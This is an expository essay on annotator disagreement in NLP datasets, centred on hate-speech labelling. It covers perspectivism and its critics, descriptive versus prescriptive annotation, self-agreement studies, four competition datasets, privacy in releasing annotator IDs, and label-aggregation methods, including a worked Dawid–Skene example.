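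Fazelpour and Fleisher add that disagreement is evidence about how much to trust other evidence. If experts disagree about a certain kind of scan, users should be less confident in a classifier trained on their labels when it classifies such scans. They reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only on subjective tasks. They also argue that people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistakes. The thirteen radiologists illustrate the risk of shared mistakes. This is a reason to recruit more varied annotators, though one could still combine their labels by vote afterwards.

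Whether a model can use the extra information has to be tested, and sometimes it can't. The model that Vitsakis and colleagues built did worse than a simpler one on the competition's measures. They still recommended their approach because they wanted to preserve minority views. That is consistent, since poor accuracy doesn't weaken the fairness argument.

Whether a model is "more accurate" also depends on what it is compared with. If researchers score a model against the majority vote, a higher score means it predicts the majority better. Someone who rejects gold standards because they misdescribe the items can't treat closer agreement with a gold standard as evidence that a model describes those items better.

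### Valette on sincerity and piecework

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, accuses perspectivists of mistaking sincerity for truth. An annotator who reports their honest opinion is sincere, but that doesn't make the opinion true of the text. His clearest target is Aroyo and Welty, who announced "a new theory of truth". Valette points out that only the first of their seven myths concerns truth, while the other six concern method. He also links perspectivism to the postmodern idea that all truths are equal, which critics blame for post-truth politics, though he concedes that perspectivists aren't offering alternative scientific truths.

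The survey reading of "valid" answers much of this. If researchers want to know what T1 thinks, they need a sincere answer. They should then stop calling that answer the ground truth about the post, and Valette is right that perspectivists are often imprecise about this.

He also notes that anyone who takes annotators' sincere reactions this seriously should ask whether they were tired, hungry or worried at the time. This problem is harder for perspectivists, because a tired person's label can be sincere and still differ from the one they would give tomorrow. A model that reproduces that label may be learning a passing mood, which is σ in the terms of Chew and colleagues, rather than a perspective.

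Valette also criticizes how annotation work is organized. He compares it to a production line, where managers design the process and badly paid workers repeat a small part of it without seeing the whole. The Perspectivist Data Manifesto, a public appeal by researchers to release disaggregated labels, objects that aggregation destroys annotators' opinions, but it mentions their pay only in a footnote. Valette concludes that perspectivism makes discrimination visible and measurable "rather than fighting" it.

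Majority voting depends on the same annotation work, so this is no reason to go back to it. But perspectivism could make annotators' conditions worse, because it may require more people to read each hateful post. Fleisig and colleagues warn that minority groups would bear an undue burden if they supplied labels without getting a better service in return. As for visibility, a pattern of some annotators being outvoted is difficult to correct if nobody has recorded it. Recording it doesn't correct it, though, so Valette's conclusion fairly describes a project that only releases the labels.

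His alternative is to spend more effort on assembling texts and less on labelling small pieces of them. Researchers could use reviews that already carry their authors' ratings, or collect all the tweets of someone known for hateful posts, so that annotators don't have to read them one by one. But someone still has to decide whose tweets to collect, and a moderator can't use a label attached to an author to decide whether post 2 should stay up.

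### Assumptions about why annotators disagree

Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism but think that both it and the older practice rest on unexamined assumptions. The older practice confuses two meanings of "bias": systematic distance from a true value, as in statistics, and prejudice, as in ordinary speech. The average label on post 2 is 0.4. If researchers take that average as the truth, T1's label of 1 is further from it than O1's label of 0, so T1 looks more biased. But distance from the average doesn't measure prejudice, and the average itself may reflect a prejudice that the outsiders share.

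Fleisig and colleagues report mixed evidence for the common assumption among perspectivists that demographic differences explain disagreement. In one study of hate speech, gender, age, education and sexual orientation didn't individually predict disagreement well. In another, race mattered, but gender and education didn't. Annotators' use of social media and their opinions about whether toxic content is a problem were also very helpful for predicting labels. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* criticizes most perspectivist work for reducing disagreement to a single demographic or social dimension.

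Some disagreements have causes that no demographic category would suggest. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan workers whose "errors" in labelling images arose because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations. They also cite an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code banning those features. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the rule than that it had the banned features, perhaps because they were thinking of the consequences for the wearer. Annotators may likewise disagree about post 2 because some of them expect the platform to ban its author. If so, researchers could remove part of the disagreement by explaining what the labels are for.

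All this weakens the case for using a few demographic groups as proxies for perspectives. It is less of a problem for methods that keep individual annotators separate, because they don't depend on why T1 and O1 differ. Fleisig and colleagues still want researchers to consult people from varied backgrounds, and think it matters that these people are heard even if they often agree.

Fleisig and colleagues also ask who decides which disagreements are acceptable. Most people would reject "cat" as a label for a painting of a bird, but people disagree about which judgments of hate speech are acceptable, and researchers rarely state which ones they accept. The group wants researchers to make these choices explicitly so that others can challenge them.

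### Keeping prejudiced views

Suppose a sixth annotator despises the targeted group and calls post 1 harmless. The other five outvote this person, just as the three outsiders outvoted T1 and T2 on post 2. If outvoted views deserve to be kept, then apparently this one does too.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) make the most developed version of the objection in *Subjective Isms?*. They argue that researchers have confused hate with offence. Offence varies from person to person, but whether a statement is sexist or racist depends on whether it expresses a stereotype or prejudice that exists in the surrounding culture, and people can be wrong about that. For example, "Women need to be protected" may offend few readers and still carry a stereotype. They argue that treating hate speech as subjective therefore gives equal validity to every position on racism. They also cite a finding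 that white annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism, and they attribute such gaps to lived experience. They therefore keep the fairness argument but reject the truth argument, at least for hate speech.

Vitsakis and colleagues, including Abercrombie, had offered a reply a year earlier. They say that bias is intrinsic to annotators, datasets and models, and that removing all of it seems improbable. They would rather model it openly and boost the perspectives of marginalised people. In data about gender-based violence, for example, amplifying the bias of those affected might be preferable. They add that this openness would expose attempts to use the model to promote objectionable opinions, though they admit that someone could use the same model to manipulate the perspectives in a dataset.

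The point about visibility is persuasive because voting doesn't remove prejudice. When most annotators share a prejudice, the gold standard contains it and leaves no sign that anyone objected. However, a system can store the sixth annotator's label, or even predict it, without acting on it.

But visibility is no reason to boost T1 over the sixth annotator, since both are outvoted minorities. Vitsakis and colleagues need a further premise to justify that, such as that T1 has more at stake or knows more about the subject. Fazelpour and Fleisher supply one when they say that only "relevant" disagreement is worth protecting, and standpoint theory would probably favour T1. Standpoint theory is hard to apply to a dataset, however, because people have to achieve a standpoint, and a form that asks for age, gender and ethnicity won't show who has achieved one.

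Cercas Curry and colleagues face a similar difficulty and concede that it is probably impossible to recruit someone with the right experience for every item. They suggest letting annotators say when they lack the experience to judge, and collecting offence and hate as separate labels. O1 could then report no offence at post 2 and still recognise the stereotype in it. Researchers could keep everyone's answer about offence, since each person is the authority on their own reaction, and still look for the correct answer about hate.

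## Deciding what disagreement means and collecting labels

Collecting offence and hate as separate labels works only if annotators know which of the two they are judging. If the question on the form is only "Is this post hateful?", T1 may report a personal reaction to post 2 while O1 judges whether it breaks the platform's rules. Their labels would differ because they answered different questions, and nobody could tell this from the finished table. Researchers therefore have to decide what the labels are for before collecting them.

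### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In a descriptive project, researchers ask annotators what they personally think, as in a survey. In a prescriptive project, researchers write one belief into the guidelines and ask annotators to apply it, whether or not they agree with it. Someone studying how people perceive hate speech needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a company's content policy needs prescriptive ones, because the model should apply the policy consistently.

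The choice determines what it means when T1 and O1 disagree about post 2. In a prescriptive project, either one of them has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, so the researchers should correct the label or rewrite the guidelines. In a descriptive project, both may have answered correctly, since each gave their own opinion. Strong perspectivism therefore fits descriptive annotation. Keeping T1's label separate through training makes sense if the label records T1's view, but in a prescriptive project, doing so could preserve a misreading of the rule as if it were a viewpoint.

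Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general. Prescriptive guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so people can object to it. But they warn that whoever chooses the belief may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people take no part. Fairness is therefore already an issue when researchers write the guidelines, before annotators vote on any labels.

To show how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues took 200 Twitter posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and randomly divided 60 new annotators into three groups. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same judgment with only a one-sentence definition.

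| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 74% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The prescriptive group's score shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but not that the rule is good. The researchers asked the control group about criteria for hate speech, not about their feelings, yet its members agreed no more than the people who were giving their opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed on. So asking about criteria and adding a short definition isn't enough to make a project prescriptive.

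Researchers who leave the choice unstated risk collecting labels that neither capture an interpretable range of opinions nor consistently reflect one belief, which Röttger and colleagues call an "undesirable middle ground". They reviewed eleven English datasets on hate speech and abuse, and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach. In one of those two, annotators had eleven detailed criteria, but one was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, which they had to judge for themselves.

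MultiDomain Agreement, a dataset of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter, has a similar problem. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) created it to study disagreement, and in *Agreeing to Disagree* they argued for including different points of view. Yet they gave crowd workers only a brief definition of offensiveness and told them to judge it "independently from your opinion". People in the control group, who also had only a brief definition, seem to have given their own views, so many of these workers may have done the same despite the instruction. Some may have tried harder than others to put their opinions aside, but the labels don't show which workers did.

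### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can split even when the purpose of the labels is clear, and the right response depends on the cause of the split. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) defines human label variation as plausible variation in annotation. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. She assumes that people usually give their best judgement, so the definition doesn't cover careless clicking.

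| Cause | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A worker clicks at random to finish sooner | Remove the labels |
| Unclear task | "Berlin decided ...": should the annotator label Berlin as a place or an organisation? | Rewrite the instructions |
| Ambiguous text | "I will take this b*tch out": a person or a dog? | Supply the missing context |
| Differing views of a clear text | "I hate boomers": can a generation be a target of hate speech? | Keep the labels separate |

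The last three examples come from Khurana and colleagues. They call a text "ambiguous" if readers lack the information to interpret it, and "polyphonic" if it supports several valid views even when its meaning is clear. A text can be both. For example, "Wow, they are such a great community" may be sarcastic, and readers who agree that it is may still disagree about how serious the insult is.

Confusing the two can lead a model to learn the wrong thing about an annotator. Suppose T1 thinks the second sentence is about a woman and O1 thinks it is about walking a dog. T1 labels it hateful and O1 doesn't, but they might agree if they saw the rest of the conversation. A model trained to predict each annotator's labels separately could wrongly learn that T1 is more sensitive to insults.

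Whether a text is polyphonic also depends on the question annotators are asked. "I hate boomers" has several valid labels only until someone specifies whether age groups count as targets, which a prescriptive guideline could do in one line. Xu and Jurgens likewise point out that a text can be ambiguous under one formulation of a task but not another.

Their own classification groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. Task factors include easily overlooked details such as the number of options. In *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), eight annotators judged messages that people sent to chatbots. Alpha was 0.69 when they judged whether a message was abusive, but 0.46 when they rated the same messages on a five-point scale of severity.

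Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it can't. The HS-Brexit dataset contains a clear example of systematic variation. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) report in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* that whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants saw hate and the others didn't. Many of these tweets contained hashtags such as #illegals and #rapists. The same pattern appeared in post 2, and its repetition across a dataset is hard to explain by carelessness. But each group had only three people, so the result doesn't establish how Muslim immigrants in general would label the tweets.

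Researchers can test for carelessness directly, but they may remove genuine views along with the errors. For MultiDomain Agreement, three linguists labelled some tweets in advance, and Leonardelli and colleagues put one tweet that all three had agreed on into every batch of five. They discarded the batch if the worker got that tweet wrong, and removed all labels from workers who scored below 70% on such tweets. This catches people who click at random, but it would also exclude a careful worker who consistently disagreed with the linguists about what is offensive, although using only unanimous tweets makes that less likely.

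After this filtering, workers still split three to two on about 28% of the tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues read these tweets and found missing context, anger with no clear target and many rhetorical questions. They concluded that most of the disagreement came from genuine differences in interpretation. They also trained a classifier on the majority labels of 900 split tweets, then again after replacing those labels with random ones. The F1 score fell from 0.64 to 0.51. The majority labels were therefore better than random ones, but the experiment can't show whether the two outvoted workers on each tweet had a reason for their answer.

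Asking annotators for their reasons is more informative. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) analyses annotators' explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators often chose different labels because they judged the truth of different parts of the content, so they were in effect answering different questions. In about 13% of cases, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently.

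Researchers can't reliably infer why annotators disagree from the level of agreement alone. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that researchers first place a phenomenon on their spectrum from objective to subjective, then use its position to choose between weak and strong perspectivism. But they tie the spectrum to agreement scores, and some medical tasks score about as low as labelling hate speech. They cite kappas of .25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and .29 for detecting ischemia, a restricted blood supply, from recordings of brain activity. For tasks like these, they suggest a weak approach that identifies the most reliable judgements and gives them more weight. A low score is therefore a reason to look for the cause of disagreement, but researchers need other evidence to decide whether to keep the viewpoints separate.

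### Asking the same person twice

One way to get such evidence is to show annotators the same item again later. If T1 calls post 2 hateful in March and harmless in April, the first label may not have been a settled view. Researchers rarely check this. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how far annotators agreed with themselves.

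Abercrombie and colleagues proposed considering agreement between annotators together with each annotator's consistency over time. If annotators disagree with one another but each repeats their own answers, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. To test this, they chose 50 items with high disagreement from each of four existing datasets. They recruited US crowd workers who spoke English as a first language and had a perfect approval record, and asked them to label all the items twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people finished both rounds of all four tasks.

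| Task | Agreement with other annotators | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

About a quarter of the answers changed, and the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their answers. On offensive language, people disagreed with one another 31.7% of the time and with themselves 25.6% of the time. If each person has a fixed tendency to call a given post offensive and answers independently in each round, two people with identical tendencies would also disagree 25.6% of the time. Stable differences between people would then account for only about six of the 31.7 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect model of the annotators' tendencies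 could match at most about 85% of their labels on these items.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats every label as a viewpoint, though its size depends on the sample. The items were chosen because they were contentious, and only sixteen people annotated them. They would presumably repeat their own labels more often on posts like 1 and 4, where everyone agrees.

The attempt to identify causes was less successful. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but their categories had no significant relation to self-agreement or to agreement with others. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The proposed reading may therefore be wrong, or the categories may have been too unreliable to test it. The supposedly subjective tasks did not stand out either. The largest gap between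 self-agreement and agreement with others was on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Asking annotators to label the same item again still has a more limited use. A repeated answer is evidence against a random slip, but it doesn't show that the annotator understood the text, because someone who doesn't recognise a coded insult can miss it twice. A changed answer could mean that the annotator was careless, found the text ambiguous or changed their mind. Two studies that compared intervals found that annotators were less consistent after longer gaps, but many of the projects that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed repeated items within one session, when people may remember what they chose.

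An annotator whose labels change over time may still be competent. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert's repeated readings of three Sumerian myths, made between five weeks and ten months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often gave the parts different labels (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. The study covers only one reader and an unusual task, but it suggests that careful people can reinterpret a text when they return to it.

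### How many annotators, and how many items each

Cabitza and colleagues recommend using enough annotators to produce statistically significant majorities, and give at least 12 as an example for tasks with two possible labels. In a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, at least 10 of the 12 would have to agree. With five annotators, even a unanimous vote falls just short of significance.

Twelve annotators is a reasonable number for finding out which label most people would choose, but it gives only a rough idea of how many would choose it. If 40% of twelve randomly chosen annotators called a post hateful, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points, and reducing it to ten points would take more than 90 annotators. Röttger and colleagues also say that representing a population's beliefs about each item requires dozens or even hundreds of people. They mention a project that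 collected labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts.

A model that predicts individual annotators' labels also needs enough labels from each annotator. Suppose a team can afford 6,000 labels and wants twelve for each of 500 posts. It could hire twelve people to label all 500 posts, or 600 people to label ten posts each. The first plan gives the model 500 examples of each person's judgement, while the second samples many more people but reveals little about any one of them.

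It isn't clear how many labels per person are enough. In tests on 46 datasets, Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence that models did worse on annotators who had labelled fewer items. However, they compared annotators within the same dataset and made sure everyone had at least one label in the training data, so their result doesn't show that ten labels per person would work as well as 500. It also doesn't apply to people the model has never seen.

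Researchers also have to decide whom to recruit. Cabitza and colleagues recommend people who differ in culture, origin and expertise. Such a group is more likely to include someone like T1, but given the mixed evidence on demographics, that doesn't justify treating T1's answers as those of a whole group.

### Four datasets compared

The 2023 competition that Vitsakis and colleagues entered used four datasets with very different designs: HS-Brexit, ConvAbuse, MultiDomain Agreement and ArMIS. For ArMIS, a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman labelled Arabic tweets for misogyny and sexism. Vitsakis and colleagues calculated the alphas below for the competition data.

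| | HS-Brexit | ArMIS | ConvAbuse | MultiDomain Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,120 | 943 | 4,050 | 10,753 |
| Annotators in the pool | 6 | 3 | 8 | 819 |
| Labels per item | 6 | 3 | About 3 on average | 5 |
| Items per annotator | 1,120 | 943 | About 1,500 on average | About 66 on average |
| Alpha | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Items with full agreement | 69% | 65% | 86% | 42% |
| Released with each annotator's labels | ID, group | ID, gender, politics | ID | ID |

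Some published figures conflict. Vitsakis and colleagues give the number of MultiDomain Agreement annotators as 819 in a table and 891 in their text. The paper that introduced the dataset gives no total, and the competition's organisers say only that there were more than 800. The correct number is almost certainly 819. Five labels for each of 10,753 tweets make 53,765, or about 65.6 per person for 819 people, which matches the average Vitsakis and colleagues report. With 891 people, the average would be about 60. The organisers' table lists six labels per tweet, but their text and the original paper both give five. For ConvAbuse, Vitsakis and colleagues list four labels per item, but the totals in Cercas Curry and colleagues' paper work out at about three.

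HS-Brexit and ArMIS are the simplest datasets for predicting each annotator's labels, because every annotator labelled every item. A model can learn from hundreds of labels per person, and researchers can check its predictions for that person on new items. ConvAbuse also permits this, but each annotator skipped more than half the messages, and researchers can't check the model's predictions for those.

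A dataset can be used to predict individual annotators without representing the groups they belong to. ArMIS has one conservative annotator, who is also its only man, so nobody can separate the effects of his politics, his gender and his personal habits. The eight ConvAbuse annotators were all gender studies students in their early twenties. Their labels could support good predictions of those eight people, but can't show how anyone outside that group would react.

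MultiDomain Agreement has far more annotators and is much harder to use for this purpose. Individual workers labelled between one and 1,988 tweets. The organisers divided the data into sets for training, development (where researchers tune a model) and testing, and 91% of the annotators are missing from at least one set. Vitsakis and colleagues therefore call individual modelling "unfeasible" for this dataset. That may be too strong, since a worker missing only from the development set still has labels for training and testing. But a model can't learn from the labels of a worker who appears only in the test set. Redividing the data so that every set includes some of each frequent worker's labels would help, but a single label from a worker who labelled one tweet can't be split across sets.

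Alpha doesn't capture any of this. HS-Brexit and MultiDomain Agreement have almost the same alpha, yet six known people labelled all of HS-Brexit, while hundreds of strangers labelled MultiDomain Agreement, most of them labelling little. Annotators agreed unanimously on 69% of items in HS-Brexit but only 42% in MultiDomain Agreement. The scores are still close because most HS-Brexit labels are "not hateful", so annotators would often agree by chance, and alpha corrects heavily for that.

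The choice of items also affects the score. Leonardelli and colleagues used five classifiers to select tweets for MultiDomain Agreement, deliberately including many on which the classifiers disagreed. They estimated that workers would split three to two on about 12% of the tweets originally collected, compared with 28% of those selected. The low alpha therefore results partly from how they built the dataset.

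### What to record and what to release

The most important thing to store is an identifier that stays the same across all of an annotator's labels. Without it, five labels on a tweet contain no more information than a soft label and a count. The identifier can be an arbitrary code, since a model can learn T1's labeling habits without T1's name.

Cabitza and colleagues also suggest asking annotators how confident they are in each label. This could help separate an annotator who firmly believes post 2 is harmless from one who is guessing, and low confidence across the whole pool can indicate that an item is difficult. They recommend letting annotators say that none of the available labels fits. They also want researchers to report how they recruited, instructed and paid the annotators, how long the work took, and which labels they discarded and why. Readers of MultiDomain Agreement can tell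 from its account of discarded labels that the quality check may have removed some dissenters.

The Perspectivist Data Manifesto asks researchers to create and distribute disaggregated datasets so that others can discuss and experiment with them. But releasing these datasets can expose the annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues originally withheld the worker IDs for MultiDomain Agreement so that nobody could infer annotators' preferences or biases. Annotator-level prediction involves inferring those preferences, so withholding the IDs prevented anyone else from using the data for strong perspectivism. The version released for the 2023 competition includes the IDs.

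Background information increases the risk that annotators can be identified. The ConvAbuse paper describes its annotators as a group, and mentions that one was from the United States and one identified as Asian. If the release linked those details to IDs, a fellow student might be able to find one person's judgements on more than a thousand messages. ArMIS does link gender and political views to each annotator's labels, so anyone who knew which three people had taken part could easily tell whose labels were whose.

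Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing only the background details they need to answer their question. HS-Brexit records whether each annotator was in the target or control group, which is enough to tell post 2 from post 3. It wouldn't be enough to study whether age or education mattered, and those details are hard to collect later if the team has lost contact with the annotators. A team could collect them at the start with the annotators' consent, store them separately from the public labels, and share them only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

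## Reducing many labels to one: the weak approach

A team that has stored all its annotators' labels may still want a single label per item because its software or policy requires one. Cabitza and colleagues list several weak methods for producing one, including qualified majorities, consensus-building and weighted votes. Their 2021 list also includes copying each item once per label, which they describe elsewhere in the same paper as the easiest strong method.

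### Thresholds and discussion

A simple majority vote produces the same label whether annotators split three to two or five to none. Under the qualified majority that Cabitza and colleagues describe, researchers keep the winning label only if its lead is statistically significant, and otherwise discard the item. The remaining labels are good evidence of what most annotators think, but the model never trains on the items that divided them most. If researchers also test it only on the remaining items, its score will probably be too high. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) advises finding out why annotators disagreed before removing the disputed items, since removing them can make a dataset less diverse.

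Discussion and adjudication keep contested items in the dataset. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, had pairs of annotators discuss their disagreements, and a senior researcher chose the label if they couldn't agree. At a later stage, three workers voted on each item. The senior researcher decided only when all three gave different answers, so one person's judgement became the gold standard for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%).

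Whether this is a problem depends on what the adjudicator can look up. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements about what patients' records showed by checking the same records the original annotators had used. The haematologist also sorted the disagreements by type, separating conflicts that would change a patient's treatment from cases where both annotators were right and one gave more detail. A senior reviewer who reads post 2 has no such record to check, so their judgment is mostly a sixth opinion.

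*Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that the success of discussion can depend on whether participants know how to argue effectively and communicate inclusively, and whether they are compatible as a group. If T1 and T2 give way to three confident outsiders, discussion produces the same label as a majority vote.

### Weighting by confidence or track record

Researchers can also ask annotators how sure they are and give confident votes more weight. Suppose T1 and T2 are each 90% sure that post 2 is hateful, while the three outsiders are each 55% sure that it isn't. Adding up the confidence gives 1.8 for "hateful" and 1.65 for "not hateful", so the minority wins. This works well if the outsiders realise that they may be missing something. But someone who has never seen a coded insult before can be very sure that it is harmless, and Cabitza and colleagues list overconfidence among the biases that affect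 annotators.

A project can also weight labels by each annotator's track record, which is harder to exaggerate. *A national-scale land cover reference dataset from local crowdsourcing initiatives in Indonesia* gave each volunteer a credibility score based on agreement with experts, added up the scores behind each possible answer ("Yes", "No" or "Maybe"), and chose the answer with the highest total. Leaving out volunteers with negative scores gave the most accurate dataset, as measured against the experts' majority labels. This method needs expert answers, and most hate speech projects have none that everybody would accept.

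### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing any correct answers. They were working on patient records, where several doctors may report different things about the same patient. Their model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has a characteristic pattern of mistakes. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for users of a statistical programming language, gives a likelihood equivalent to

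P(y | π, θ) = ∏<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> ∏<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>jk</sub>(y<sub>ij</sub>)

Here y<sub>ij</sub> is the label that annotator j gave item i, and y is the set of all the labels. The possible true labels are numbered by k, and π<sub>k</sub> is the share of items whose true label is k. θ<sub>jk</sub>(y<sub>ij</sub>) is the probability that annotator j gives the label y<sub>ij</sub> to an item whose true label is k. Because the true label is hidden, the formula sums over every possible k, weighting each by its probability.

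If researchers knew the true labels, they could easily work out how often each annotator was wrong, and if they knew the error rates, they could work out the probable true labels. They know neither, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote.
2. Estimate π, and each annotator's error rates θ, as if those labels were right.
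3. Use π and θ to calculate the probability of each possible true label for each item, which is proportional to π<sub>k</sub> ∏<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>jk</sub>(y<sub>ij</sub>).
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels, and stop when the estimates barely change.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, where category 1 covers only 20% of items. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two wrongly assign category 1 to 40% and 30% of category 2 items, while the third rarely misses a category 1 item. Combining these error rates with the category frequencies gives category 1 a probability of only 11%. If both categories were equally common, the probability would still be only about 34%, so the error rates alone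 would reverse the vote.

Researchers still use the model, for labels from language models as well as from people. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to merge the labels of two language models, with 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the model's key assumption is that annotators respond independently given the true label. The radiologists' shared mistakes on the knee scans break this assumption. When most of them misread the same image, the model would probably assign very high confidence to the wrong label. The assumption also fails if T1 and T2 both recognise an insult that the outsiders don't.

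### One round on the four posts

A single, simplified round of the Dawid–Skene model on the five annotators' labels for the four posts shows what can happen to a minority. This round gives each annotator one accuracy score and uses it once, whereas the full model estimates separate error rates for hateful and harmless posts and repeats the process many times.

First, score everyone against the majority vote. Four posts are very few, so the scores need smoothing: (correct + 1)/(4 + 2), as if each annotator had labelled two more posts and got one right. Each vote then gets a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)). (Without the smoothing, O1 and O2 would have perfect scores and infinite weight.)

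| Annotator | Matches with the majority | Smoothed accuracy | Weight | Label for post 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 2 of 4 | 3/6 | 0 | Hateful |
| T2 | 3 of 4 | 4/6 | ln 2 | Hateful |
| O1 | 4 of 4 | 5/6 | ln 5 | Not hateful |
| O2 | 4 of 4 | 5/6 | ln 5 | Not hateful |
| O3 | 3 of 4 | 4/6 | ln 2 | Not hateful |

The weights for "hateful" on post 2 add up to ln 2, and those for "not hateful" add up to ln 5 + ln 5 + ln 2, or ln 50. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of "hateful" are now 2 to 50, or 1 to 25. That is a probability of 1/26, or about 4%, although 40% of the annotators called the post hateful.

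T1 has no influence. Someone who labelled every post by coin toss would also match the majority about half the time, so the score can't distinguish T1 from a person who never read the posts. A worker who cheated by clicking "not hateful" every time would match the majority on three posts out of four and even earn more weight than T1.

More posts wouldn't necessarily help. If the targeted group kept disagreeing with the outsiders about the same kind of insult, the researchers would estimate more precisely how often T1 differs from the majority, but they would still call it an error rate. A second round wouldn't help here either if each post's winning label became its new provisional label, because the winners haven't changed and the weights would stay the same.

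But the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the researchers begin with the same labels except that post 2 is hateful. T2 now has a perfect score, T1, O1 and O2 have three matches each, and O3 has two. The weighted vote then favours "hateful" on post 2 by 10 to 4, a probability of 71%, and leaves the other posts unchanged. Repeating the procedure gives the same labels again, and this solution fits the table almost as well as the first, with 15 of the 20 judgements matching instead of 16. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that EM can end up far from the best solution if it starts badly. Here there is little mathematical reason to prefer one solution over the other, and the result depends on which side has more votes at the start.

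According to the same paper, log-odds weights are risky when the accuracy estimates are noisy. It proposes a less extreme weight, which for two categories is 2 × accuracy − 1. T1's weight would still be zero.

The full model does better with the worker who always clicks "not hateful". Passonneau and Carpenter show that a label has no effect on the result if the annotator would have given it regardless of the true category. They also point out that a biased annotator can still be informative. If T1 calls too many posts hateful, a "not hateful" from T1 is strong evidence that the post isn't hateful. Treating T1 as biased is sensible if T1 really is over-sensitive, but the model cannot account for the possibility that T1 might be right about post 2 and the majority wrong, unless other annotators' labels support it.

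### Removing careless annotators

Projects also use such scores to decide which annotators to keep. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* describes scoring annotators by how far they deviate from the majority vote, among other methods. Managers can retrain or remove annotators with low scores, and can give high scorers bonuses or let them adjudicate. In the invented example, managers might remove T1 and let O1 and O2 adjudicate later disagreements.

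Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often this kind of filter removes the wrong people. They needed datasets that still contained the labels of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, 19 of them marked as spammers by the project, had judged 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowd workers, 40 of them marked as spammers, had answered 16 questions about their experiences of the work. The researchers ranked the annotators by three reliability measures, removed those with the lowest scores, and checked whom they had removed.

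On the survey, no measure identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, two of the measures helped a little, but only if they removed very few people, ideally the lowest 2–4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers' labels looked much like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Genuine annotators' answers varied more, so a filter based on the assumption that spammers answer at random tends to remove people who disagree.

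CrowdTruth, the measure that reduced variation most, is Aroyo and Welty's own, and it did so even though it makes allowances for ambiguous items.

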